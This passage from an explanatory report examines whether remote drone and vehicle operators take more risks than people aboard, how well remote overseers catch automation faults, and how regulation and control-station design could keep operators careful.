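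However, the paper contradicts itself about what participants saw. Its table of missions lists all five ratings as wrong in the mission described elsewhere as starting with three right ones. If the table is correct, participants gave high trust scores to a system that was always wrong, and the explanation about first impressions fails. Hostile boats also added to the workload in some missions but not others. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, this is weak evidence that early accuracy shapes trust.

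### More drones than a pilot can watch

A pilot may also lose a drone by not paying enough attention to it. *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), by a student at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a computer model of a pilot who flies a fighter while commanding drones in air-to-air combat. The model predicted that the pilot could handle the fighter and up to three drones against four enemy aircraft with an acceptable workload, provided that the drones had considerable autonomy and the pilot used a mixture of commands.

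In the model, the pilot's workload peaked during heavy communication. The results also suggested that communication with the drones might suffer or come late during an air-to-air fight. So the pilot may have the least attention to spare for the drones when they are most likely to meet an enemy. But this is a prediction about a simulated pilot, and a frightened person might behave differently, for instance by concentrating on surviving and ignoring the drones altogether.

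If so, a drone that flew into enemy fire without new orders would look like one the pilot had chosen to sacrifice. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the pilot knew the drone was in danger and had time to call it back. A similar problem arises with remote pilots, who may take a risk because they lack information or because they are willing to accept it.

### Shields, scouts and first shooters

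Pilots could use uncrewed wingmen to absorb an enemy's missiles, look for threats ahead or take the first shot. After his defeat in 2020, Banger said that in combat he would "love" to have an autonomous aircraft make the head-on gun attack that he was reluctant to make himself. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security argued similarly for small autonomous aircraft, telling Halpern that losing one is "not as big of a deal".

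These remarks show only how people expect pilots to behave. Few, if any, published experiments have measured how readily pilots sacrifice uncrewed wingmen, or whether they do so more readily when they are in danger themselves.

A hypothetical example shows why it could. Either a crewed fighter or a drone has to fly first into range of an enemy missile battery. The fighter is worth 100 units and the pilot's life 900. Assume for simplicity that the pilot dies if the fighter is shot down. The drone is worth 50 units and is much more likely to be hit.

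| First aircraft within range | Chance of losing it | Value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed fighter | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Drone | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Drone, including its later value as protection | 80% | 80 | 64 |

Sending the drone is clearly right, even though it is four times as likely to be shot down. A pilot who does so accepts a higher risk of losing a machine to avoid risking a life.

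The last row includes the protection the drone could have given later in the flight. If being without it adds 3 percentage points to the chance that the enemy shoots down the fighter, losing the drone adds a further 30 units of expected loss. A pilot in danger therefore has a reason to conserve drones, which an operator on the ground does not. Being aboard could make the pilot sacrifice drones freely at the start of a mission but protect the last one on the way home.

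Drones could also change when a pilot uses force. A fighter pilot who can send a drone closer could stay out of range and learn more before deciding whether to fire, like the remote pilot in the earlier missile example. But a frightened pilot could also order the drone to fire early from a position the pilot would not have dared to enter, in which case the drone would protect the pilot but not the person it fired at.

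Researchers could study these choices by asking pilots to direct the same drones from a fighter cockpit and from a ground station, with identical displays and information. In each exercise, an enemy could "shoot down" the fighter but not the ground station. If pilots sent drones ahead sooner from the fighter, self-protection would be a likely reason. Because nobody would die, the exercise would show how pilots respond to the thought of being shot down rather than to real fear.

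### Other pilots' willingness to share the sky

Civilian pilots may also have to fly near uncrewed aircraft that they don't direct. AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* compares two surveys on this. In 2022, Lakshmi Vempati, Sabrina Woods and Scott Winter surveyed 380 US pilots about highly automated aircraft carrying passengers in shared airspace. Professional pilots were more willing to operate near these aircraft when a pilot was aboard than when someone monitored them remotely.

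The surveyed pilots may have preferred having a pilot aboard because they believed that person would be more careful to avoid a collision. They may equally have thought that a pilot aboard could see other traffic better, or respond without waiting for a radio link. Their preference is not evidence that this arrangement is safer.

In Selim Ozyurek's 2026 survey, 52 pilots at a US flight school imagined flying a small Cessna near uncrewed aircraft. Their responses did not differ significantly between remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft. Neither kind had a pilot aboard, so the result doesn't conflict with the 2022 finding. The uncrewed aircraft also flew separately from crewed traffic in both of the survey's scenarios, so participants had little reason to worry about who controlled them.

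Every participant read the remotely piloted scenario first, so the order could have affected their answers. Some qualification groups contained only one to three people, too few to compare pilots with different qualifications. The main comparison was less limited by the small sample because each person answered about both kinds of aircraft. With 52 people, a simple comparison of this type could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. Ozyurek called the results inconclusive and warned against taking them to mean that pilots don't care who or what is flying the other aircraft.

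## Can a remote human still act as a safeguard over automation?

Organisations that automate a vehicle often rely on a person at a control station to catch the automation's mistakes. To correct a mistake, that person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, care enough to act, and have the time and authority to do so.

| Step | How the loss of shared fate could weaken it | What else can make it fail |
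|---|---|---|
| Notice | An overseer who feels safe may check less often | Boredom, missing sound and motion, a warning that never comes |
| Understand | Little direct effect | Confusing displays, old data, unfamiliar automation |
| Care enough to act | The loss will hurt somebody else | An employer that rewards finishing the job |
| Have time | None | Control delay, a lost link, two problems at once |
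| Have authority | None | Software that refuses the command, confusion over who is in charge |

An invented example shows why it matters which step fails. Suppose an overseer notices 70% of dangerous faults, understands 90% of those, cares enough to act on 98% of the ones they understand, and has the time and authority to deal with 90% of the ones they care enough to act on. The overseer then stops about 56% of the faults. Caring enough to act every time would raise that only to 57%, while noticing 90% of the faults would raise it to 71%. Putting the overseer in danger would therefore help little unless it also made them notice more faults.

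### Boredom in the control room

Hobbs suggests that staying alert with little to do may become one of the greatest human-factors problems in remote flying. He cites a 2006 study by Thompson and colleagues, who found high levels of boredom, reduced mood and chronic fatigue among Predator pilots. The researchers considered the control station itself a major cause of the boredom.

If the control room causes the problem, a better room might help even though the pilots would be in no more danger than before. Hobbs warns that removing windows or banning visitors to reduce distraction may make the work more monotonous. Comfortable, quiet surroundings also make it harder for a tired person to stay awake.

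Boredom and distraction affect pilots in the cockpit too. In October 2009, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew more than 100 miles past their destination, Minneapolis, while using their laptops. They had been out of radio contact for over an hour. The risk to their own lives did not keep them attentive. One flight can't show whether remote crews lose concentration more often, though. A fair comparison would need shifts of the same length with equally little to do.

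### Trusting automation too much

Reliable automation can make people less watchful. *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (Blitch, 2012) describes two flight-simulator experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. People whose automation detected malfunctions with consistent reliability made significantly more monitoring errors than those whose automation was less consistent. Blitch also summarises research by Mica Endsley and colleagues, in which people who relied on automation could lose track of the situation and take longer to detect and respond to problems.

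Nobody was in danger in the simulators, so the 1993 result shows that complacency can develop without danger, but it doesn't show that safety causes complacency. Accidents show that people also miss automation's failures when their own lives depend on noticing them. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. The plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people, including the pilots.

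Few, if any, experiments have compared automation bias in the same people when they are in danger and when they are not. Danger might reduce the bias without removing it.

Blitch's own experiment tested whether people can take over competently from automation. He trained 20 students on a Predator simulator, and automation helped half of them with some manoeuvres during the middle part of the training. All the students then had to land the aircraft, which they had not practised, and the group that had received help did worse. An overseer who notices a fault may therefore lack the skill to act on it, which would be just as true in a cockpit.

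### When nine pilots stepped in

*Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from companies. Each pilot described one occasion when they chose to intervene in automated flight and another when the system intervened or prompted them to.

Pilots began nine of the interventions themselves. Three were to avoid bad weather, three dealt with faults that the system had not yet reported, two corrected a mistaken input, and one avoided other air traffic. The responses to unreported faults are the best evidence here that a remote human can be a useful safeguard, because the pilots noticed something that the automation had missed or had not yet flagged.

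The interviews can't show how often pilots miss such faults, because Grindley and colleagues asked only about events that had not ended badly, and pilots could not describe problems they never noticed.

When the pilots explained what had helped or hindered them, they talked mostly about noticing and understanding what was happening. They most often mentioned what the displays showed (215 times), the state of the aircraft (197), the technology (131) and monitoring the system (107). Old or incorrect sensor data could look normal. One pilot recalled wondering, "What's lying to me? What's not lying to me?" Pilots who had worked close to the aircraft said that hearing and seeing it had helped them decide what to do.

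Remote pilots who had flown crewed aircraft trusted their drones less than those aircraft, so their physical safety does not seem to have made them complacent. One pilot took a precaution even though a crash would not have hurt them. They kept the drone's speed higher than usual because they did not trust the automation to manage the wing's angle to the airflow, which can cause a stall if it gets too steep.

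But distrust helps only when the automation is actually wrong. Another pilot said automatic speed and height controls could appear to do the opposite of what the pilot had asked, creating an urge to take over "until you realize what it's doing". An overseer who takes over at that moment may interrupt automation that is working correctly. Pilots also said they often had no choice but to trust the system, because they could not fly the aircraft manually.

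Hobbs records two more successes. In one, a crew had failed to update the route their aircraft would follow if it lost its link, and the old route would have taken it into high ground. The crew taking over spotted the error. In the other, a remote pilot saw traffic approaching on a display and asked air traffic control about it, but the controllers had no information. The remote pilot, whose own safety was not at stake, turned the camera to find the other aircraft and moved out of its way. The remote pilot described the other aircraft's pilot as "completely oblivious".

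### Enough time and clear authority

A second of satellite delay matters less to a supervisor than to somebody steering. Hobbs describes a proposed standard for keeping uncrewed aircraft clear of other traffic, based partly on acting about 35 seconds before the closest approach. One second is about 3% of that time, but a supervisor who takes 30 seconds to notice the traffic uses up most of it. If the aircraft get too close, Hobbs expects that the uncrewed one will need to be able to avoid a collision by itself, because the link might be down.

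A lost link can also cut off the pilot's radio contact with air traffic control, since the aircraft usually relays the pilot's voice. One crew lost their link and then found they did not have the controllers' phone number. They had noticed the problem and wanted to act, but they could do very little during the few minutes it took to get through.

Authority can be less clear on the ground than in a cockpit. A remote pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues that several people feel responsible for the aircraft, so "many people run" to the control station when something goes wrong. They might spot something the pilot has missed, but each might also assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

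### One supervisor for many drones

Delivery companies want one person to supervise dozens of drones, which spreads that person's attention much more thinly. According to ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a group of universities for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), US rules for small commercial drones then prohibited one person from operating several at once. The researchers reviewed about 100 papers and found no field studies in which drones flew missions like those companies are planning. Most of the experiments used simulators, with groups of two to twenty vehicles.

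ASSURE's project was going to include simulations with human participants, but a 2021 revision dropped those simulations and expanded the computer modelling. The researchers ran their model 8,875 times, with one simulated person supervising up to 100 delivery drones. The number of drones and how many took off together often had the largest effects on the supervisor's workload, although most effects were small or absent.

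In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) then tested real pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company. Each of six pilots supervised about 30 simulated drones for an hour, then an average of 76 for another hour, with up to 96 in the air at once. Sensors tracked signs of effort such as heart rate and eye movements, which the researchers used to estimate workload on a scale of 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

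No pilot's estimated workload reached that level. A model built with the same software ASSURE used greatly overestimated workload, predicting average scores of 78 in the lighter session and 92 in the busier one. The pilots' own ratings averaged 18 in the busier session, and a score below 20 counts as having too little to do.

However, the pilots were slow to notice a change in the weather. Near the end of the lighter session, the researchers replaced the weather report with one showing high winds, which should have led the pilots to pause new flights. More than two minutes later, four of the six had not noticed or reacted, according to their answers to a test question. Three still answered incorrectly more than five and a half minutes after the change.

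Adams and colleagues report that the pilots answered over 92% of the questions about the situation correctly. That figure is misleading because most of the questions came when the pilots did not need to do anything. In the lighter session, 12 answers depended on the pilot having reacted to the weather, and 7 were wrong.

The pilots did better in the busier session, but they all did it second, after practising in the lighter one. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of practice from that of supervising more drones. The weather report was also plain text on a slide instead of the pilots' usual tool, which may have made the change easier to miss, although the researchers had told them roughly when to expect an update.

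Results from Adams and colleagues suggest that a supervisor can miss an important change without being overloaded. The researchers also say their results "debunk" the theory that pilots perform worse when they have more aircraft to supervise, but six pilots from one company are too few to support such a strong conclusion.

Supervising more drones might help people stay alert. Suppose each drone needs help once every 1,000 flying hours on average. Someone watching one drone would wait about 125 eight-hour shifts for a problem, while someone watching 100 would see one about every ten hours. But several drones can have problems at the same time. High winds can affect every drone in an area, and Hobbs notes that a single failure has sometimes cut the links of several aircraft at once.

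### Switching off a safeguard to finish the job

Automation can also act as a safeguard when the remote operator loses contact with the aircraft, though the operator can weaken that safeguard. When the link drops, the aircraft keeps following its last instructions while a timer runs. If the link does not return before the timer runs out, the aircraft starts a programmed procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a chosen point.

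The pilot in Hobbs's chapter whose aircraft kept turning for home set the timer to "just short of the actual mission duration". Suppose the timer was set to nine hours for a ten-hour mission, and the link failed permanently after two hours. The aircraft would have turned back almost at once with a five-minute timer, but now it would keep flying until an hour after the mission should have ended, when it might not have enough fuel to get home. Until then, it would be flying among other aircraft with nobody able to change its course.

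This pilot noticed a problem, understood its effect on fuel, cared enough to act, and had the time and authority to do so. The result was still a weaker safeguard, because the pilot's concern was the mission. An organisation that relies on human oversight therefore has to consider what its overseers are trying to achieve.

A moderate timer setting might have been enough. If 48 of 50 outages lasted less than three minutes, a three-minute timer would have prevented 48 of the 50 turns and kept most of the protection. The pilot did not say how long the outages lasted, so it is unclear whether this would have worked.

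A pilot's choice to disable a protection may have little to do with sharing the vehicle's fate. Repeated false alarms and pressure to finish a mission could lead either a remote pilot or one aboard to do it. A pilot aboard cannot lose the link to the controls as a remote pilot can, but cockpits also have nuisance warnings, and Blitch mentions concern in aviation about accidents caused by ignored alarms.

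### Taking over an aircraft full of passengers

The hardest case for remote oversight would be an airliner whose only pilot falls ill. *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, describes single-pilot operations as flying a commercial transport aircraft with one pilot aboard, assisted by advanced automation, ground operators, or both. Supporters hope to save money without making flights less safe.

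Airlines now rely on the second pilot when the other becomes incapacitated. This happened in November 2022 on an Envoy Air flight from Chicago to Columbus, Ohio. According to FLYING's *Incident Proves Two-Pilot Operations Are Critical for Part 121*, the first officer returned the aircraft safely to Chicago, though the ill pilot later died.

A ground pilot might not notice such an emergency as quickly. ALPA's *Reduced Crew Operations and Pilot Incapacitation* (2023) discusses a pilot named Clark, whom colleagues resuscitated, and whether anybody would have realised in time if he had been flying alone. ALPA is a pilots' union with an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, but the question is fair. Somebody in the next seat can see a pilot slump or become confused, and can give first aid. A person on the ground may know only that a radio call has gone unanswered.

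In *Single-Pilot Incapacitation in commercial aviation*, Vizioli, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) examined a plan in which ground operators monitor flights, help the pilot when needed and take over if the pilot is incapacitated. After several evaluations, including two simulation campaigns, they concluded that the plan could be robust. In one version of this idea, each aircraft would have its own ground operator during departure and arrival, and one operator would look after several aircraft in cruise.

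The stage of flight determines how long the operator has to act. An aircraft 1,000 feet above the ground and descending at 700 feet per minute will land or crash in about 86 seconds. If the operator needs 30 seconds to realise that the pilot is unconscious and another 30 to take control, about 26 seconds remain. In cruise the operator may have hours, but one who has been watching several flights must first work out what is happening on this one.

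Joslin is more concerned about how much risk a remote pilot would accept on the passengers' behalf. A calculation suggests that this danger depends on how little the pilot cares about them. Suppose a crash would kill all 150 passengers and any pilot aboard. For simplicity, suppose also that the pilot considers only those lives and sets a limit on crash risk as in the earlier weather calculation.

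| Weight the pilot gives to each passenger's life | Loss as a pilot aboard counts it, in lives | Loss as a remote pilot counts it, in lives | Remote pilot's limit compared with the limit aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 151 | 150 | 0.7% higher |
| One-tenth | 16 | 15 | 7% higher |
| One-thousandth | 1.15 | 0.15 | 7.7 times as high |

Even a pilot who cared about the passengers only a tenth as much as they should would behave almost the same aboard the aircraft or at a remote station, because the passengers' lives would still outweigh the pilot's own. Joslin's concern becomes serious only if the pilot hardly thinks of the passengers as people. In experiments, students were more cautious with a friend's physical safety than with their own, which makes such indifference less likely, but the passengers are strangers to the pilot, so the finding may not apply to them.

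This result does not cover how danger affects attention. A ground pilot who fully values the passengers' lives could still be slower to notice that they need help. Noticing therefore looks like the weaker step in the plan, unless the system can reliably detect that the pilot has stopped responding.

### When the pilot aboard means harm

Shared fate protects passengers only if the pilot wants to live. In 2015, the first officer of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard. Joslin suggests that someone on the ground could conceivably have prevented the crash by disabling the onboard controls and flying the aircraft remotely.

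Deliberate crashes by pilots are much rarer than pilot incapacitation. The trade magazine Pro Pilot counts six homicide-suicides by airline pilots since 1970 and puts the chance that one pilot becomes incapacitated at one in a million per flight. If airlines had made a billion flights over that period (a round number for illustration), each with a single pilot, the pilot would have become incapacitated on about 1,000 of them, compared with the six deliberate crashes.

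Pro Pilot puts the chance of losing both pilots on the same flight at one in a billion. If the two events were independent, it would be one in a trillion. Shared causes, such as fumes or bad food, could explain the higher figure. A pilot on the ground would be safe from those causes, which is an advantage of not being aboard.

Remote control could also create a new way to attack an aircraft. Someone on the ground could crash it and survive, so fear of death would not deter them. Suppose ground takeover prevented half of the six deliberate crashes per billion flights. If the same system allowed intruders, dishonest staff or software faults to cause more than three new crashes per billion flights, passengers would be in greater danger than before.

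Single-pilot flying makes the choice harder because there is no second pilot who might stop the first. An airline would then have to trust either the pilot in the cockpit or the people and software that could override that pilot.

### What do the rules require of the human?

Aviation rules mostly address who may fly and whether they are fit to. According to Hobbs, the FAA said in 2013 that each uncrewed aircraft joining ordinary civil airspace would need a pilot, that no pilot would control more than one at a time, and that autonomous flights would not be allowed. For small commercial drones, the FAA's Part 107 rules require remote pilots to pass a knowledge test but not a flying test.

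*How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026) compares the rules in several countries. US rules apply general fitness standards, with few requirements specific to the mental demands of flying drones. European operators must carry out a risk assessment that covers the crew's training and condition, but national authorities and the operators largely decide what is adequate. The UK regulator promotes a checklist covering illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue, and food and drink, though a pilot who passes every item could still miss a change in the weather.

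Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight more directly. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles therefore cover authority and much of noticing and understanding, but people who are aware of automation bias may still give in to it.

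The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves civil aircraft, including drones, largely to aviation law. EU officials must take Article 14 into account when they write certain aviation rules, but the article does not directly bind drone makers the way it binds makers of, for example, AI software for screening job applicants.

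The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show clearly what the system is doing. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, such as a drone that carries only cameras.

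The directive comes closer than the other rules to requiring evidence about human performance, because it calls for realistic operational testing. A good test would include the people who will use the weapon. But the directive, Article 14 and the aviation requirements described here don't set a minimum share of dangerous faults that an overseer must catch in time.

Proving that overseers reliably catch faults would take many trials. Overseers who caught 30 test faults in a row might still miss up to about 10% in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 1%, an organisation would need them to catch about 300 in a row. The test faults would also have to come without warning during ordinary shifts, since people who expect a test are likely to pay more attention.

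### Could a calm overseer do better?

A remote overseer has some advantages. Fear won't narrow their attention or make them rush, they can sacrifice an empty aircraft to protect people on the ground, and smoke in the cabin can't disable them. An employer can replace a tired overseer mid-flight. Hobbs adds that control stations in different time zones could reduce night work. He also expects a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display to be more aware of other aircraft than a cockpit pilot who has only the view out of the window.

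These advantages depend on how the employer organises the work. Ley and Carnaroli cite NASA incident data in which 58% of people reporting on drone flights worked alone, so many drone pilots have no colleague to take over or check their decisions. Remote work is not always calm, either. One of the nine pilots in the Southampton interviews described being "at capacity" during an event and mentioned how hard it is to pay full attention at a low point in the body's daily rhythm.

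A remote overseer's calm is most useful once they know there is a problem. If an alarm signals an engine failure, a rested person with good displays may choose a landing site better than a frightened pilot aboard. But if the weather gradually worsens without an alarm, the same calm person may not look. Researchers could test this by measuring separately how long overseers take to notice a fault and how well they then respond. If remote overseers were slower to notice but responded better, they would be a good safeguard in emergencies that the automation can detect, but a poor one in those it misses.

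## What can designers do to keep remote operators careful?

The right remedy depends on whether the operator doesn't know about a risk or doesn't mind taking it. Playing engine noise in the control room can't help a pilot who knows about the storm ahead but doesn't mind losing the aircraft. If the pilot's screen doesn't show the storm, a talk about responsibility won't help. Some decisions are dangerous enough that a designer may prefer not to leave them to the operator.

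### Do richer cues improve control?

Joslin wants engineers to explore whether control stations could provide "virtual shared fate". His suggestions include vibration, engine noise, the sound of rain or hail, glare, the smell of smoke and a virtual-reality headset, perhaps with gusts of wind and sudden changes in temperature. He reports no test of these cues. Some would give the pilot useful information, since a smell of smoke could reveal a fire. But a crash still wouldn't hurt the pilot, so the cues could make a danger clearer without making the pilot less willing to accept it.

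Motion is one of the more expensive cues to provide. In *A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025), 20 people drove a real Toyota Prius around a small test track. Each person drove from inside the car, from a remote station on a moving platform, and from the same station with the platform switched off. The platform helped remote drivers sense the road surface, but it made no significant difference to their speed, steering, acceleration or performance on any of the driving tasks.

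This experiment also compared the same people aboard and remotely, which few of the studies described so far have done. When driving remotely, participants left more room around an obstacle and stopped further short of a line. Schippers and colleagues suggest that they may have been more cautious at the obstacle or judged distances poorly. The paper's results section reports higher speeds in remote driving but its discussion reports lower ones, so it's unclear whether participants drove faster remotely or aboard. The speed limit was 11 km/h and a safety driver was present, so participants were in little danger even when aboard.

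In *The Influence of Motion-Cueing, Sound and Vibration Feedback on Driving Behavior*, Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues (2024) tested motion, sound and vibration cues with a virtual car. Participants had the best experience with all three together. Sound and vibration improved their sense of speed, but motion did not significantly improve performance in the more dynamic of the two driving scenarios.

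Results for immersive displays vary with the design. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026), people steering a robot with a joystick hit the walls less often when they could aim its camera by turning their heads. They captured nearly all their targets whichever controls they used. But *Deformation of the panoramic sphere into an ellipsoid to induce self-motion* (2025) found no benefit from distorting the picture to make operators feel they were moving. The median number of collisions was 40.5 without the effect and 42 with it, and only 6 of the 20 participants preferred it.

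Immersion can also be tiring. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested four displays with ten people, who rated mental demand at 14.8 in virtual reality and 7.7 in augmented reality, which adds graphics to a view of the real scene. Collisions did not differ significantly between displays, but ten people are too few to rule out a useful difference. In *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026), users strongly agreed that vibrating controllers helped them avoid collisions, though this was their opinion, not a measured effect.

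Fewer collisions are evidence that operators have better control, but not that they are more careful. An operator who sees the walls more clearly might drive faster, as participants landing drones did once they trusted an automated assistant. To test whether operators are more careful, researchers would have to give them a choice, such as between a short route through a narrow gap and a longer one around it.

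### Does sound slow people down?

People may take more risks when they hear less engine noise. *The influence of auditory feedback on speed choice, violations and comfort* (2011) tested this with a driving game played at different noise levels. People who heard no engine noise, or only 65 decibels, drove faster than those who heard 75 or 85 decibels. Low noise was also associated with more driving violations.

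The players may have driven faster because they misjudged their speed. In *Auditory feedback influences perceived driving speeds*, seven people watched pairs of driving scenes and judged whether the second was faster or slower. When the researchers reduced the noise inside the car by 5 decibels, all seven judged the speeds to be lower. Sound could therefore make drivers slow down by correcting their perception of speed, without changing how much risk they will tolerate.

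A remote driving station should probably play the vehicle's sound at a realistic level, as long as the operator can still hear alarms and other people. Hobbs says researchers need to identify which extra cues help remote pilots most and show that the benefits justify the cost and complexity.

Cues also do little for an operator who has stopped paying attention. Hobbs suggests letting pilots work standing up, or monitoring their alertness with devices like those in locomotive cabs. A pilot kept awake by such a device could still fail to check the weather. Tener and Lanir describe a control centre that could use physiological measurements of alertness to help decide which operator should assist a car. That could keep drowsy operators off difficult tasks, but operators might object to constant monitoring.

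### Making the danger matter

Some operators may see a danger clearly and still not care enough about it. Three of the experts who tried Tener and Lanir's design worried that its game-like view would encourage this indifference, but a more realistic view also has drawbacks. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Control in a Digital Twin* (Vona, Amer and colleagues, 2025), 19 people flew a real drone while wearing a headset that showed a virtual copy of the room. Participants made smoother control movements with a view from the front of the drone than with views from behind it, but they also strayed further from the intended path and found the task more mentally demanding.

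A designer could keep the more useful outside view but make it look less like a game, for example by showing camera images of pedestrians instead of cartoon figures. Vona and colleagues didn't measure risk-taking, so their experiment can't show whether this would make operators more careful.

Another proposal is to show the operator who could be hurt. The display might mark schools and crowds below an aircraft's route, or show the passengers in a remotely driven car. A map of people at risk could help a pilot choose where to bring an aircraft down in an emergency. An out-of-date map, however, could show an empty field where a fair is being held, and the pilot could steer towards the crowd.

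Operators could also receive feedback after each shift on how close they came to causing harm. They learn this slowly from crashes alone. A pilot who accepts a 1% chance of a crash on every flight has about an even chance of completing 69 flights without one, and may conclude that the risk was small. Harris and colleagues found a similar drift in how cockpit pilots judged risk. Reports of near misses could counter this drift, but pilots might try to hide near misses if employers used the reports to punish or rank them.

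Accountability is more directly linked to moral hazard because it gives the operator a personal stake in the outcome. However, the investment and road-salting experiments on accountability had mixed results.

The wrong penalty could also make a pilot more dangerous to others. In the earlier example of an engine failure near the coast, gliding over a town to an airfield had an 80% chance of success, but ditching in the sea caused less expected harm. Suppose the employer penalises the pilot only for losing the aircraft, and sets the penalty at the aircraft's value of 50 units. The expected penalty is 10 units for trying to reach the airfield and 50 for ditching, so the pilot has a strong reason to fly over the town. It would be better to judge the pilot on the total expected harm when they made the decision, even if nobody was hurt.

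Training could ask remote pilots to act as if they were aboard. Joslin recommends considering shared fate when selecting, training and licensing pilots who will carry passengers, but gives no evidence that this changes their decisions. The instruction suits an aircraft with passengers better than an empty one. A pilot who imagines being aboard the empty aircraft near the coast might try to reach the airfield, which might be reasonable if the pilot really were aboard. Asking the pilot to imagine a friend living in the town may be safer, because students were more careful with a friend's physical safety than with their own.

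Employers could instead recruit people who have flown crewed aircraft. In an experiment summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, these pilots stayed closer to the planned path than non-pilots, but were no better at monitoring traffic or estimating its relative direction. This result supports hiring pilots for their flying skill, but gives little evidence about their willingness to take risks.

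### Limits that don't depend on attitude

Automatic limits can protect people from a careless operator or one with poor information. A speed limit for remote driving could fall as the delay grows. In the earlier braking example, a vehicle with a half-second delay had to slow from 36 to 30 km/h to stop in the same distance. If the delay rose to one second, the limit would have to fall to about 25 km/h.

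A speed limit can make a car obstruct faster traffic. It also doesn't ensure that the operator steers well. A Tesla operator hit a fence at 8 mph.

An altitude limit could stop a pilot who wants a better picture from flying too low, but it could also prevent a necessary descent, such as one to avoid a helicopter. The software would have to let collision avoidance override the limit, and engineers would have to test the two together.

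Traffic displays can help before an automatic manoeuvre becomes necessary. The proposed standard that Hobbs describes uses distances of 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, as well as the 35-second margin. In simulations by Rorie and colleagues, pilots reacted sooner, made smaller manoeuvres and came too close to other aircraft less often when the display suggested a range of manoeuvres than when it only showed the traffic. They reacted faster still when it recommended a single manoeuvre, but Hobbs says that kind of display would face much stricter certification requirements. It could also lead pilots to follow a bad recommendation without checking it.

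Automatic collision avoidance is the last resort, but a system that often swerves for no reason may annoy operators so much that they switch it off. In a hypothetical example, a drone meets a real collision threat once in 10,000 flights, and engineers can choose between two systems.

| Avoidance system | Threats stopped when switched on | Needless swerves per 10,000 flights | Flights with it switched on | Threats stopped overall |
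|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 99% | 50 | 50% | 49.5% |
| Less sensitive | 90% | 5 | 95% | 85.5% |

The less sensitive system protects more people because operators leave it on. Forbidding them to switch off the more sensitive one would raise its protection to 99%, but its needless swerves can also endanger people. As a compromise, operators could disable it for a few minutes before it switches itself back on. The employer could use a record of these interruptions to find and fix the causes of false alarms.

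### When the link fails

Safe behaviour after a lost link depends on where the aircraft is. According to Hobbs, an aircraft near an airport may need to begin its lost-link procedure within a few seconds, while one elsewhere may be able to continue safely for much longer. Pilots may have to update the procedure as often as every ten minutes, or about 60 times on a ten-hour flight. A pilot who has a 1% chance of forgetting each update has about a 45% chance of missing at least one during that flight.

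Software could update the procedure automatically and reject any route that would take the aircraft into high ground or use too much fuel. It could also adjust the timer to suit the surroundings. One pilot set the timer to almost the length of the mission because the aircraft repeatedly turned for home, which automatic adjustment might have prevented.

But frequent automatic changes could leave the pilot unsure what the aircraft would do. Air traffic controllers also need to know, and Hobbs notes that a simple manoeuvre is easier to include in a flight plan than one that changes throughout the flight. Designers therefore have to choose between a procedure that suits each location and one that people can remember.

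Regaining the link can be dangerous too, because the aircraft could make a sudden manoeuvre if the pilot moved the controls during the outage. Hobbs says pilots must prevent this. A designer could make the aircraft hold its course until the pilot confirms the new settings, although this would delay an urgent manoeuvre.

### Two actions before destroying an aircraft

Flight termination may be the right choice, but it can't be undone. Hobbs and Lyall recommend that the pilot take two separate and dissimilar actions to start it. For example, the pilot might lift a cover and turn a key, then select the aircraft's name on a screen. Pressing the same button twice would be weaker protection, because a single slip or a fallen object could press it twice.

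Suppose a pilot accidentally performs each of two actions once in 1,000 flights. If the slips are unrelated, the pilot will make both on one flight in a million. If the first action leads to the second out of habit one time in ten, the rate rises to one in 10,000. The actions therefore have to be different enough that pilots don't learn to perform them as a single routine.

The extra action takes time, and an aircraft descending at 3,000 feet per minute loses 250 feet during a five-second delay. That could matter if hills are about to block the link. The extra action also doesn't help a pilot who hesitates because they want to save the aircraft. Practice in choosing a crash site may help that pilot more than another safeguard against accidents.

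### What might an AI learn from people in no danger?

Engineers often use imitation learning, which trains software on recorded examples of human decisions, called demonstrations, to do what the person did in similar conditions. The software may learn to take or avoid the same risks as the people who gave the demonstrations, unlike a program trained with rewards and penalties, as in AlphaDogfight.

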